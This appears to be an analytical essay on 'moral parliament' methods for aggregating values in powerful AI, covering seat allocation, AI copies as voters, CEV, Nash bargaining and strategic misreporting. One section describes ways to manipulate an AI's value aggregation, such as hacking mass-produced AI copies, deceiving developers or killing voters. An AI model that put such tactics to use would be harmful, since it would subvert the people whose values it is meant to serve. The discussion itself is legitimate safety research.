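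Good figures for the public are harder to find, because large surveys usually cover particular cases rather than moral theories. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues put trolley problems to 70,000 people in 42 countries. Around 80% approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five, but only about half approved of pushing someone in front of it to save the five. A consistent utilitarian would approve of both. The results suggest that many people aren't consistent utilitarians, but they don't show which theory, if any, those people hold.

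Some philosophers think there is no fact about which moral theory is correct, so they can't allocate seats by each theory's probability of being correct. They may still feel torn between several views and want a parliament to settle the matter, but the seats would then measure how strongly each view attracts them.

### Counting people

Allocating seats by population treats people as equals even if some of them are probably wrong about morality. Yudkowsky writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the programmers of a powerful AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Under what Baum calls the procedural justification, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He contrasts this with the claim that crowds make better decisions than individuals. That claim needs a standard for better decisions, and using the crowd's own opinion as the standard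 would be circular. Someone who accepts the claim could treat popular support as evidence for a theory and raise their credence in it, without giving every person a seat.

A designer who allocates seats by counting people must also decide how to count those who are themselves unsure which view is right. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, one for each of 100 people, and each person has 10% credence in utilitarianism and 90% in some other view. Utilitarianism gets 10 seats if the designer divides each person's seat in proportion to their credences, and none if the whole seat goes to the view they favour most.

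Counting favourites can also exaggerate a view's support. If all 100 people have 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two other views, utilitarianism gets every seat, although everyone thinks it is probably false. As with the favourite-theory rule, splitting utilitarianism into two variants at 20% each would leave it with no seats.

Counting fractions avoids both results, but most people have never assigned a probability to a moral theory, so the designer would have to infer the numbers from a survey or behaviour. A compromise is to give each person one delegate who represents all of that person's views. Each delegate would need a method for dealing with moral uncertainty, such as a small parliament of its own. If 100 people were like Bostrom's donor, who is 10% utilitarian and gives away part of their income, their delegates might all support some giving. If the small parliaments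 failed to agree and followed their largest blocs, utilitarianism would again have no influence.

Seats meant to be allocated by population can also end up being allocated by participation. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many people didn't want to hear. Baum suggests that counting each individual once might have worked better. A parliament that allocated seats by the volume of user feedback would likewise give too much weight to the most vocal users.

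### Who belongs to the population

Baum divides the design of an AI that follows society's values into three decisions about standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). A designer can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a popular vote, because the AI needs a method before it can start, and someone must decide who can vote before a vote is held. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

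Even among living humans, standing is controversial. By Baum's figure, about a quarter are under 15, and excluding them could change the result on questions where the young tend to disagree with the old. A designer might also want to exclude people with murderous values, but someone would have to define who they are, and ideas about who counts as mad or dangerous have changed greatly over time.

How an AI measures people's views can matter as much as whose views it counts. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains against present ones, in which estimated discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. If these are annual rates, then at −6% a benefit a century away counts almost 500 times as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Baum attributes much of the variation to differences in method. He also describes an environmentalist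 who drives fast. An AI that watched her drive would record a preference for speed, while one that gave her a questionnaire would record a preference for saving energy. In a parliament, the choice of method could determine which value system gets her seat.

### Voters that can be copied

Human populations grow slowly enough that a head count stays roughly accurate for years, but AI populations might grow too fast for that. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note that software can reproduce easily and quickly when hardware is available. If every AI copy counted toward the allocation of seats, one AI that doubled its numbers 33 times would have about 8.6 billion copies, more than the number of humans alive. At one doubling a day, this would take 33 days.

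Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny AIs a vote merely because they would win. He compares this to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But granting them votes could leave everyone else with almost no influence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Baum cites, would avoid the dilemma by not building AIs that deserve a vote. Baum replies that those could be some of the most useful AIs.

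Another solution is to make copies share the original's vote. If an AI with one vote made 999 copies, each of the thousand would get a thousandth of a vote, so copying would not gain any votes. This seems fair on the day of copying, when all thousand have the same values and memories. After ten years of separate lives they might want very different things, and it would be harder to justify giving each only a thousandth of a vote, since human children don't have to share their parents' votes. The designer could instead require permission to make a copy that will have a full vote, but then whoever grants permission controls the size of the electorate.

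Allocating seats by credence avoids the problem because a million copies of a utilitarian AI provide no more evidence for utilitarianism than one copy does. The same holds for a very large human family.

### Seats for animals and future people

Animals don't need seats in a parliament of theories, since delegates for theories that give weight to animals' interests can speak for them. In a parliament of individuals, animals have only the protection that human delegates choose to give them, unless the designer gives animals standing. Baum imagines robots that manage livestock and learn their values only from humans. These robots might make factory farming worse by replacing farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals.

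Animals can't answer a survey. An AI could observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but humans would have to decide how to turn the results into votes and how many votes each animal gets. If every living thing had an equal vote, bacteria would outvote everyone else. One could give less weight to less sophisticated minds, but Baum points out that the same rule would give humans less weight than a superintelligent AI.

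Future people are even harder to allocate seats to, because the parliament's own decisions affect how many of them will exist. In the earlier example, the total and average utilitarians were comparing a future with 10²⁰ beings and one with 10¹⁰. If the designer gives a seat to everyone who might exist in either future, almost all the seats belong to people who would exist only in the larger one, and their trustees would presumably vote for it. The allocation rule would then decide the question before any debate. If the designer seats only the people who will exist whatever the parliament decides, there may be hardly any. A fixed share for trustees of future people, such as 10% of seats, avoids both problems, but any particular percentage is hard to justify.

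Baum raises the same issue for posthumans, people so changed by technology that they no longer count as human. If most humans would prefer to stay as they are, an AI that consulted only humans might never let posthumans exist. Giving posthumans standing would mean weighing their wish to exist against the wishes of people already alive.

Yudkowsky would consult only humans who exist now. Everyone else counts only as far as these humans would care about them after reflection. Baum worries that people tend to care too little about the future, so future beings would need representation of their own. They disagree partly about how much reflection would change people's minds.

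### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated views with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his request without giving him what he wanted. The case for extrapolated views is that moral opinions can also rest on ignorance. If people in the slave-owning society accept slavery because of false beliefs about the people they enslave, correcting those beliefs might change their votes without relying on a developer's credences.

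Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but that they might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

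In the 2004 version of CEV, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference held by 60%. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a 2016 description of the proposal borrowed Bostrom's parliament to deal with disagreement, so that extrapolated delegates representing billions of humans would negotiate and vote. This combines allocation by population with allocation by extrapolated views, since every living person has a delegate, but the delegate may act on values that the person has never held.

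The result depends on how the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that the programmers choose where to start. He wants the AI to model people as they would develop together, partly because social life encourages niceness. Baum is less confident, because groups also produce conformity and favour their own members, and many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. The designer must also decide how long the imagined reflection should last.

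More reflection may not make people's values better. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he started thinking about it, and treats this as a case of reflection making someone's values worse. Baum acknowledges that one case tells us little about how often this happens. Someone who agreed with Benatar would also call the change progress. The people in the slave-owning society might have been just as alarmed by their descendants' views. So we can't tell from an alarming result whether the extrapolation has corrected a mistake or introduced one.

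Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it is attributed to. In his example, Fred would agree with a short-distance extrapolation as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. A designer can check an extrapolation by giving people the relevant facts and asking what they think, but only if the distance is short. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, because one that simply obeyed could grant Fred a wish that killed him.

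Yudkowsky proposes some safeguards. The AI should stop, or ask a programmer for help, when its predictions become too uncertain, and it should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a reason to protect existing cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. But later in the same document, he says these rules about agreement might not belong in the initial design, because they could make it too hard to adopt better ones. Stopping when predictions are uncertain also doesn't help if the AI is confident and wrong.

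### A parliament of possible selves

An AI has to extrapolate each person's views before it can combine those of billions of people. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in ideal advisor theories, which hold that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to want it. David Sobel raised four objections to these theories in 1994. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) argue in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that a parliament can avoid three of them.

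In their version, the AI simulates one person many times, starting at different ages and following different paths of development. Some of these possible selves then form a parliament in which they vote and trade. The results serve as evidence of what is good for the person, whereas ideal advisor theories are usually meant to define it. Evidence can be useful without being perfect, so some objections to those theories matter less here.

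Sobel's objections and their replies are as follows.

- A person has many ideal versions, one for each moment of life, and they may give conflicting advice. The parliament combines their advice by voting and trade.
- An adviser may have to experience many lives to compare them, with amnesia in between so that one life doesn't colour the next. When the memories return, the adviser may no longer be able to judge those lives as they felt at the time. No delegate in the parliament goes through this process.
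- The same process might drive the adviser insane. The reply is again that the parliament doesn't use it.
- The adviser, used to a far better existence, might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this objection may still apply.

One possible reply to the last objection is that the delegates could judge an ordinary life by how it feels to the person living it, instead of by how much they would lose by returning to it. They might also advise improving the life instead of ending it, if they could.

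The other replies have drawbacks. No delegate has lived every life, so none can compare them all, and some may misjudge the lives they have not lived. Accurate simulations might also be conscious, in which case the AI would have obligations to the people it had created.

The parliament also doesn't fully answer the complaint about conflicting advice, because someone has to allocate its seats. Suppose simulations of a woman tend to become utilitarian if they start from her at 20 and religious if they start from her at 60. The mix of starting ages would then largely determine which values the AI attributes to her. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing delegates at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". If 70 of 100 simulated selves were insane, a random group of ten would have an insane majority more than four times out of five.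 The designer could screen them for sanity, but a self that had reflected far beyond our present ideas might fail the test too.

An AI that allocates seats by extrapolated views must also choose between fractions and favourites. If it predicts that each of 100 people has a 40% chance of becoming utilitarian after reflection, and that no other outcome is as likely, it could give utilitarianism 40 seats by splitting each person's seat according to the probabilities, or all 100 by giving each seat to that person's most likely view.

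### One town under six rules

An invented town of 100 people shows how much the basis for allocating seats can matter. Its inhabitants divide their credence among utilitarianism, a duty-based ethics and a religious tradition.

| Number of people | Utilitarianism | Duties | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 30 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The AI's developer, who lives elsewhere, has 50% credence in utilitarianism, 40% in duties and 10% in tradition. Two forecasters predict what the townspeople would believe after long reflection. The first thinks most of the 60 traditionalists would change their minds. The second thinks most would keep their views and half of the 10 utilitarians would come to accept strict duties. All these numbers are made up, including the forecasts in the table below.

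| Basis for 100 seats | Utilitarianism | Duties | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's credences | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Population, counting fractions | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Population, counting favourites | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Extrapolated views, first forecaster | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Extrapolated views, second forecaster | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Equal seats for each view | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |

Utilitarianism gets between 5 and 50 seats depending on how seats are allocated, although the townspeople's views stay the same. If negotiations fail and every delegate votes for their favourite option, the utilitarians win under the developer's credences, the traditionalists win under both population counts, and the supporters of duties win under both forecasts. The last row produces a three-way tie.

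If every view gets equal seats, a designer can change each side's share by choosing how to divide the views. Listing total and average utilitarianism separately, for example, would raise the utilitarians from a third of the seats to half. So the rule is not as neutral a compromise between the others as it may look. It resembles the United States Senate, which gives every state two senators regardless of population, an arrangement Baum notes was meant to protect small states from large ones. But the number of states isn't up to whoever counts the votes.

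### Changing the count on purpose

Anyone who knows what each rule would produce can choose the rule whose result they prefer. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that designers can choose "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". In the invented town, a utilitarian designer could argue that influence should follow evidence, and a traditionalist could argue that every person should count equally. Both arguments are respectable, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the designer believed the one they gave. Fixing the rule before anyone surveys the town would help, though less so for credences, because developers already know their own.

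Once the rule is fixed, people can try to change what it counts. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and builds a powerful system that follows the values of everyone alive, and another that invests in weapons and kills everyone in the first. The AI then follows the attackers' values. Slower methods include encouraging births in some groups and forcibly sterilising others, and governments have done both. If AIs count, a group could mass-produce AIs that share its values. An attacker might then be able to change the votes of all those copies with one hack.

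The other bases also have weaknesses. If seats go by credence, an outsider can hack the system or deceive the developers. Extrapolated views may be harder to influence with propaganda, because reflection might undo its effects, but killing people would still change the result if the AI consults only the living. Individuals might also lie about their own values under any of these rules. Baum draws most of his examples from elections, wars and genocides, since the few AI systems that combined people's values in 2024 existed mainly for research. These examples show what people have done for political power, and influence over an AI able to reshape the world might be worth more to them.

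A designer could remove the reward for killing by fixing the list of voters early and keeping a record of their values, so that people who died would keep their seats. This would also stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies later. But any list of living people already reflects past violence. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhuman life and future generations more than other populations do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive without genocide. Leaving the list uncorrected would in effect reward the killers' descendants with extra seats, but it is hard to say how far back a correction should go.

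Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include teaching ethics, which also changes people's values, so he needs a way to tell good manipulation from bad. The parliament's own rules may not provide one. If only living adults have standing, murdering an opponent breaks no rule about who counts, because the victim no longer has standing. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard that doesn't come from adding up people's values.

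Baum suggests, as one possibility, an AI that mainly maximises total experienced welfare and lets society decide wherever this would sacrifice little welfare. That would defeat the purpose of a parliament meant to prevent a universe of utilitronium, because almost every large request to keep something else would mean giving up too much welfare. A narrower rule, such as one that nobody may gain seats by killing, would address the worst of Baum's examples without deciding what the universe should contain.

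## Turning seats into influence

How much influence a value system gets from its seats depends on how the parliament makes decisions. In the invented town, counting favourites gave tradition 60 of the 100 seats. Under simple majority rule, tradition's delegates can win every vote, so the other 40 delegates have no influence. Influence also depends on what happens if the talks fail and how many questions the delegates discuss together.

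### Majorities and lotteries

Under majority rule, a view that goes from 49 of 100 seats to 51 gains full control, and further seats add no power. If no view has a majority, views with very unequal numbers of seats can have equal power. With seats divided 49, 49 and 2, any two views can outvote the third, so the view with 2 seats is as useful an ally as a view with 49.

Equal seats don't guarantee equal influence. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes three theories with equal credence. One ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and the last C above A above B. So two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on A against B and puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and puts the winner against A, A wins. If the delegates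 vote sincerely in each round, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome, even without holding any seats.

Under proportional chances voting, each of the 100 seats would add one percentage point to a view's chance of winning. Bostrom introduced the pretended lottery to remove what he called the "artificial 50% threshold", but it removes the threshold only from the delegates' expectations. The outcome still depends on the threshold whenever the delegates fail to compromise, as they usually will on a single yes-or-no question.

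Actually holding the lottery would remove the threshold but not the insensitivity to stakes. In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the Nash formula, with the lottery as the disagreement point, this person should eat meat with 90% probability. Under expected choiceworthiness maximisation, they should probably refrain, since they would lose little by doing so.

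### What happens if the talks fail

The Nash formula requires a disagreement point, which is what each theory gets without a deal. A trade union can estimate what its members would lose in a strike, but there is no comparable fact for theories held by one person. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore choose the disagreement point by how good the results are. They consider each theory's worst outcome, the random dictator point, and a status quo fixed from outside.

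The worst-outcome point gives every theory the lowest score it could get from any available option, even if no single option is worst for all of them. Its attraction is that it favours nobody in advance, so any difference in weight has to come from the exponents. It also guarantees each theory a minimum. Suppose the solution gives theory $i$ a gain of $x_i$ over its worst outcome, and another feasible option would give it $y_i$. If the agent can also choose lotteries between options, the solution must satisfy

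$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{y_i}{x_i}\le 1$$

because otherwise a small step toward the other option would raise the Nash product. Now let the other option be theory $i$'s favourite. None of the terms is negative, so theory $i$'s own term can't exceed 1, and $x_i$ must be at least $p_i$ times its best possible gain. A theory with 10% of the weight thus gets at least a tenth of what it could have hoped for.

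Using the worst-outcome point as the fallback would also have helped with the ten utilitarian variants. With the random dictator point, the egoists got up to 18% of the resources with 10% of the seats. If every party's fallback is zero and the weights stay the same, the egoists get 10% of the resources, however little the variants like one another's favourites.

The problem is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, a grant-maker with four applications who splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans.

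| Proposal | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst scores are 10 for the all-species view and 0 for the other theory. Eradication has a product of 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two proposals have products of zero, so he funds eradication. Adding the rat experiments lowers the all-species view's worst score to −50. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication has 65 × 9 = 585, so he funds the cash transfers. Eradication still scores 5 points higher than cash transfers on the all-species view, but that difference is now small relative to their gains of 65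 and 60 over the worst score.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to take the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no theory can do better without another doing worse. The rat experiments aren't on it, so their scores no longer count. But if the humans-only view scored them at 10.1, they would be its favourite option and would belong on the frontier. A delegate who could add such an option could use it to threaten the others.

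The random dictator point uses only each theory's favourite, so the rat experiments in the table can't affect it. It also matches what the delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament expect if they make no deal, and one commenter in the thread couldn't see how to justify any other choice for that set-up. But it isn't well defined when a theory has several favourites, and similar theories with different favourites can have very low fallbacks.

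An outside status quo could be what happens if the agent does nothing, or what it would do on non-moral grounds. Another commenter suggested the life of a typical person, who is kind to their family, gives a little to charity, cheats slightly on their taxes and doesn't murder anyone. A designer can describe such a baseline in advance, and adding an option doesn't change it. In a parliament of living people, it may also be close to what would happen if they didn't agree.

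However, some status quos give a tiny theory everything. Suppose one theory has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and each scores its own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0. The status quo scores 0 for the small theory and −200 for the large one. The large theory gains 201 from its own favourite and 200 from its rival's, which is almost no difference in proportion, while the small theory gains either 0 or 1. The Nash product is highest if the small theory gets its favourite for certain. In general, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ as the favourites of the large and the small theory, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this happens when

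$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-d_1}\times\frac{u_2(a_2)-d_2}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

In the example, the left side is about 0.010 and the right side is 0.005. Any status quo with a value below −99 on the large theory would have the same effect. A designer who took an uncontrolled AI race as the status quo could come close to this case if the race were a catastrophe on almost every view but acceptable on one fringe view.

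A theory on which all outcomes are equally good causes a problem at any of these points. Its gain from every option is zero, so every product is zero and, as Greaves notes, the formula gives almost no guidance. The obvious fix is to leave such theories out of the product, since they don't favor any option.

### Counting weight twice

Using both the random dictator point and the exponents counts each theory's weight twice. The random dictator point already includes the weights, because a theory with 90% of the weight wins the lottery 90% of the time, and the exponents include them again.

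To see the size of the effect, take two theories with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the agent can give them any scores *x* and *y* of at least zero with

$$x^2+y^2\le 1$$

Either theory could score 1 if the other scored 0. The lottery gives them 0.9 and 0.1, well inside the quarter circle, so some deal would give both higher scores.

| Disagreement point | Exponents | Larger theory | Smaller theory |
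|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Equal | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | Equal | 0.957 | 0.289 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.160 |

The weights have no effect in the top row. They are applied once in each of the two middle rows, which give fairly similar results, and twice in the bottom row, where the smaller theory gets about half as much as in either middle row. The smaller theory also loses about 70% of the benefit of negotiating there, since its gain over the lottery is 0.06 instead of roughly 0.2.

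A commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* thread worked through the same case and concluded that the smaller theory does better under equal bargaining from the lottery than under weighted bargaining from zero. The correct figures show the reverse. The commenter gave about (0.98, 0.16) for weighted bargaining from zero, which is close to the result of counting twice.

This mistake appears in Greaves's slides, which use credences as exponents and a credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point. The list of candidates in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allows the same combination. It does no harm when the lottery is already on the Pareto frontier, because then there is no gain to share out. This is the case when two theories with linear values divide one budget.

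Equal exponents with a weighted lottery would avoid counting weight twice, but they are not clone independent. If the designer lists the larger theory twice, its gain appears twice in the product, and the result moves from (0.957, 0.289) to (0.970, 0.241). Letting all 100 delegates bargain as separate parties would fix this, but it would also restore the credence exponents and so count weight twice. Of the four combinations in the table, only credence exponents with an unweighted disagreement point count weight once and are clone independent.

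### How much to put on one agenda

Jenny's two choices, about killing and about money, show how much the agenda matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give her options these scores, with utilitarianism's score first and common-sense morality's second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

For utilitarianism, the choice about money is worth 19 points and the choice about killing is worth 1. For common-sense morality, these values are reversed. If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, each theory's worst score on the frontier is −10. Measured from that score, the compromise at the top right gives both theories a gain of 19, while each theory's favourite option gives the other no gain. Measuring from the random dictator point, which is 0 for both, leads to the same compromise.

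If she takes the questions one at a time, the formula rescales each theory's stakes within each question, so 1 point counts as much as 19. With equal credences, it recommends a fair coin flip for each question. This creates a one-in-four chance that she kills someone and funds the homeless shelter, which is far worse than the compromise according to both theories.

Small differences in seats also matter more on a narrow agenda. Suppose the utilitarians have 51 delegates and the other side has 49, and the agent follows the largest vote. With two separate motions, the utilitarians win both, which is worth +10 to them and −10 to their opponents. With one combined motion, they expect only 0.2 from the lottery, so they accept the compromise, which is worth 9 to them.

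Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem when the issues are separable, because the best choice on each issue is also part of the best overall plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the problem a serious point against the bargaining approach, since any agenda short of a whole-life plan seems arbitrary.

Plant is less worried, since planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. He also suggests that a majority might restrain itself on a narrow question because a minority overruled today may refuse to cooperate later, when the majority wants something from it. That is plausible for a diner who will order many more meals. But a very powerful AI might make some irreversible decisions that leave nothing important to bargain over afterwards, and the threat of refusing to cooperate later would then give the minority little protection.

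A commenter in the thread proposed adding dummy motions that never take effect, so that delegates always have something to trade. The commenter called this quite ugly, but a worse problem is that a delegate might give up the one real motion in return for winning a dummy one.

### Giving each theory its own resources

Another way to turn credence into influence is to give theories resources. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) work out Plant's earlier variant in detail and call it a "moral marketplace". Each theory's representative gets resources in proportion to the credence in that theory, and can spend them as it likes or make contracts with the other representatives. If they make no contract, each spends its own share, and that outcome is the disagreement point.

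In the opening case, Jane is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and to local soup kitchens. Neither representative can offer the other a better deal than spending its own share on the cause it prefers, so Jane splits the money in proportion to her credences. This fits the common intuition that she should split it, and some large donors divide their giving in roughly this way.

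Trade matters when the theories' projects interfere with each other. Suppose Jane is split evenly between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One representative wants to fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, but both see some value in bed nets against malaria. Each gives a score of 10 to spending Jane's whole fortune on their own project, −10 to spending it on the other's and 3 to spending it on bed nets. Splitting the money evenly between fertility treatment and contraception would cancel out and score 0 for both, so they agree to spend everything on bed nets.

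With 80% credence in utilitarianism, the deal is only partial. Without a contract, the utilitarian scores 6 and the anti-natalist −6. The Nash formula with equal exponents puts about 44% of the money into bed nets and the rest into fertility treatment, which raises the scores to about 6.9 and −4.3. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and say that the choice between equal and credence exponents is unimportant for their purposes. It matters in this example because the credences already determine each theory's share of the money. Credence exponents would cut the nets to 36% and the anti-natalist's gain from 1.7 to 0.7. But equal exponents let a theory improve its terms of trade by being listed twice, even though its initial share of the money would not increase.

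Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that the marketplace, like other Nash approaches, needs no common scale and resists fanaticism. A religion in which Jane had almost no credence would control almost none of her money, however many souls it promised to save. The marketplace also limits the demands of morality. George has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give his savings to the poor, but more in a common-sense view that permits him to buy a car. He has to give away only the share allotted to Singer's view, because the common-sense representative doesn't mind how its own share is spent.

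The main objection is that the approach assumes what it should explain. Each representative owns a proportional share before any bargaining starts, so the bargaining doesn't produce the proportional division. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that they build it in, but reply that the market analogy gives their disagreement point a motivation that the other candidates lack. I don't think this settles the matter, because an account of how owners trade doesn't establish what each of them should own to begin with.

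The case for proportional ownership therefore rests largely on intuition, and similar intuitions seem mistaken in other cases. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd mentions that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered one bond fund and four stock funds put four fifths into stocks. He accepts that this seems irrational, but reports that his intuition about moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection.

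It is also unclear what should be proportional to credence. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If each theory's score rises linearly with its share of the money, the random dictator and worst-outcome points both lead to a 60–40 split. Lloyd shows that the split is often different when one theory's score is not linear. Suppose the health theory's score is the square root of its share, and the other theory's score equals its share. With weight counted once, the Nash formula gives health about 43% of the money from the worst-outcome point or 48% from the random dictator point, while the marketplace still gives it 60%.

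Dividing the money in proportion to credence doesn't divide satisfaction in the same proportion here. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to the health theory and 0.4 to its rival. The marketplace gives them 0.77 and 0.4, so the health theory gets the whole benefit of avoiding the lottery. The formula's 43% split gives them 0.65 and 0.57. Someone who thinks credence entitles a theory to resources will prefer the marketplace, while someone who thinks both theories should gain from an agreement will prefer the formula.

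When a choice involves nothing that the representatives could own, each gets a lottery ticket instead of property. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals. The agent is split evenly between a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. The lottery is therefore a coin toss over which shaft to block, with an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9 (their table has 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice), so the representatives agree to that before the draw.

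If an agent uses a random draw to decide whether to push a man called George in front of a trolley to save two people, 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing him gives a 10% chance that the agent will do it. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is for the agent to take whichever option would be most likely to win the draw, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. George is then safe at 10% credence, but at 51% the agent would certainly push him.

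## What a delegate gains by misreporting its preferences

The calculations so far took every delegate's preferences as known. In practice a designer would have to learn them from the delegates or from the people they speak for, and these sources may gain by lying. How much they gain depends on the rule. (Whether a designer could simply make simulated delegates honest is a question for the next section.)

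### Exaggerating in vote trades

A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* argued that every rational delegate will overstate its preferences when trading votes. Suppose delegates rate each motion from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). A delegate at 0.45 is almost indifferent, so agreeing to vote yes looks like a small concession. If it claims to be at 0, the same vote looks like a large concession and should earn the delegate more in return. The commenter concluded that all delegates would report only 0s and 1s, much as politicians present themselves as firmly for or against everything.

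To calculate the gain, we need a currency for the delegates to trade in. Another commenter suggested shares of total say in the parliament, where one point is a 1% chance that a theory gets its way. Suppose one delegate, the buyer, would gain 10 points from a motion passing, and another, the seller, would lose 1 point by voting for it. If they split the net benefit evenly, the buyer gives the seller 5.5 points for the vote and each gains 4.5. If the seller claims it would lose 9 points, the buyer gives it 9.5, so the seller gains 8.5 and the buyer 0.5. But if the seller claims a loss of 11, there is no deal and neither gains anything.

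The most extreme claim isn't always the best one. When delegates can demand any amount in a trade, the best lie is to demand just under the most the other delegate would give, which the liar may not know. A scale from 0 to 1 makes extreme claims safer, because everyone expects them, but the ratings then no longer show how strongly anyone feels. The commenter thought delegates would swap votes one for one, and that the delegates who cared about a motion more than any other motion would mostly decide it. Someone replied that one-for-one swaps seemed like a bug, since a delegate with nothing valuable to trade should be able to offer several votes for one.

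Lies can also prevent a compromise. Suppose 51 delegates favour option A and 49 favour option B, and each side scores its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Compromise X is worth 0.8 to the 51 and 0.6 to the 49, while compromise Y is worth 0.6 to the 51 and 0.8 to the 49. Both sides prefer either compromise to the lottery they expect, which is worth 0.51 to the 51 and 0.49 to the 49. But the 51 could claim that Y is worth only 0.5 to them, and the 49 could claim that X is worth only 0.4 to them. Each side would then appear to prefer the lottery to the compromise that favours the other.

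| | The 49 are honest | The 49 lie |
|---|---|---|
| The 51 are honest | 0.7 and 0.7, if they toss a coin between X and Y | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| The 51 lie | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.51 and 0.49, from the lottery |

If both sides lie, neither compromise seems acceptable to everyone, and all the delegates vote for their favourites. They expect a lottery, but the agent counts 51 votes to 49 and picks A. The majority gets everything it wanted, although neither side planned this.

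### Sinking a compromise under score voting

In score voting, each delegate gives every option a score from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord note that maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to this system with strategic voting and negotiation ruled out. Suppose the same groups of 51 and 49 delegates have one compromise option, C, which every delegate scores at 0.8.

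| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 51 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score from each of the 49 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Honest total | 51 | 80 | 49 |
| Total if the 51 score C at 0 | 51 | 39.2 | 49 |
| Total if the 49 respond by scoring C at 1 | 51 | 49 | 49 |

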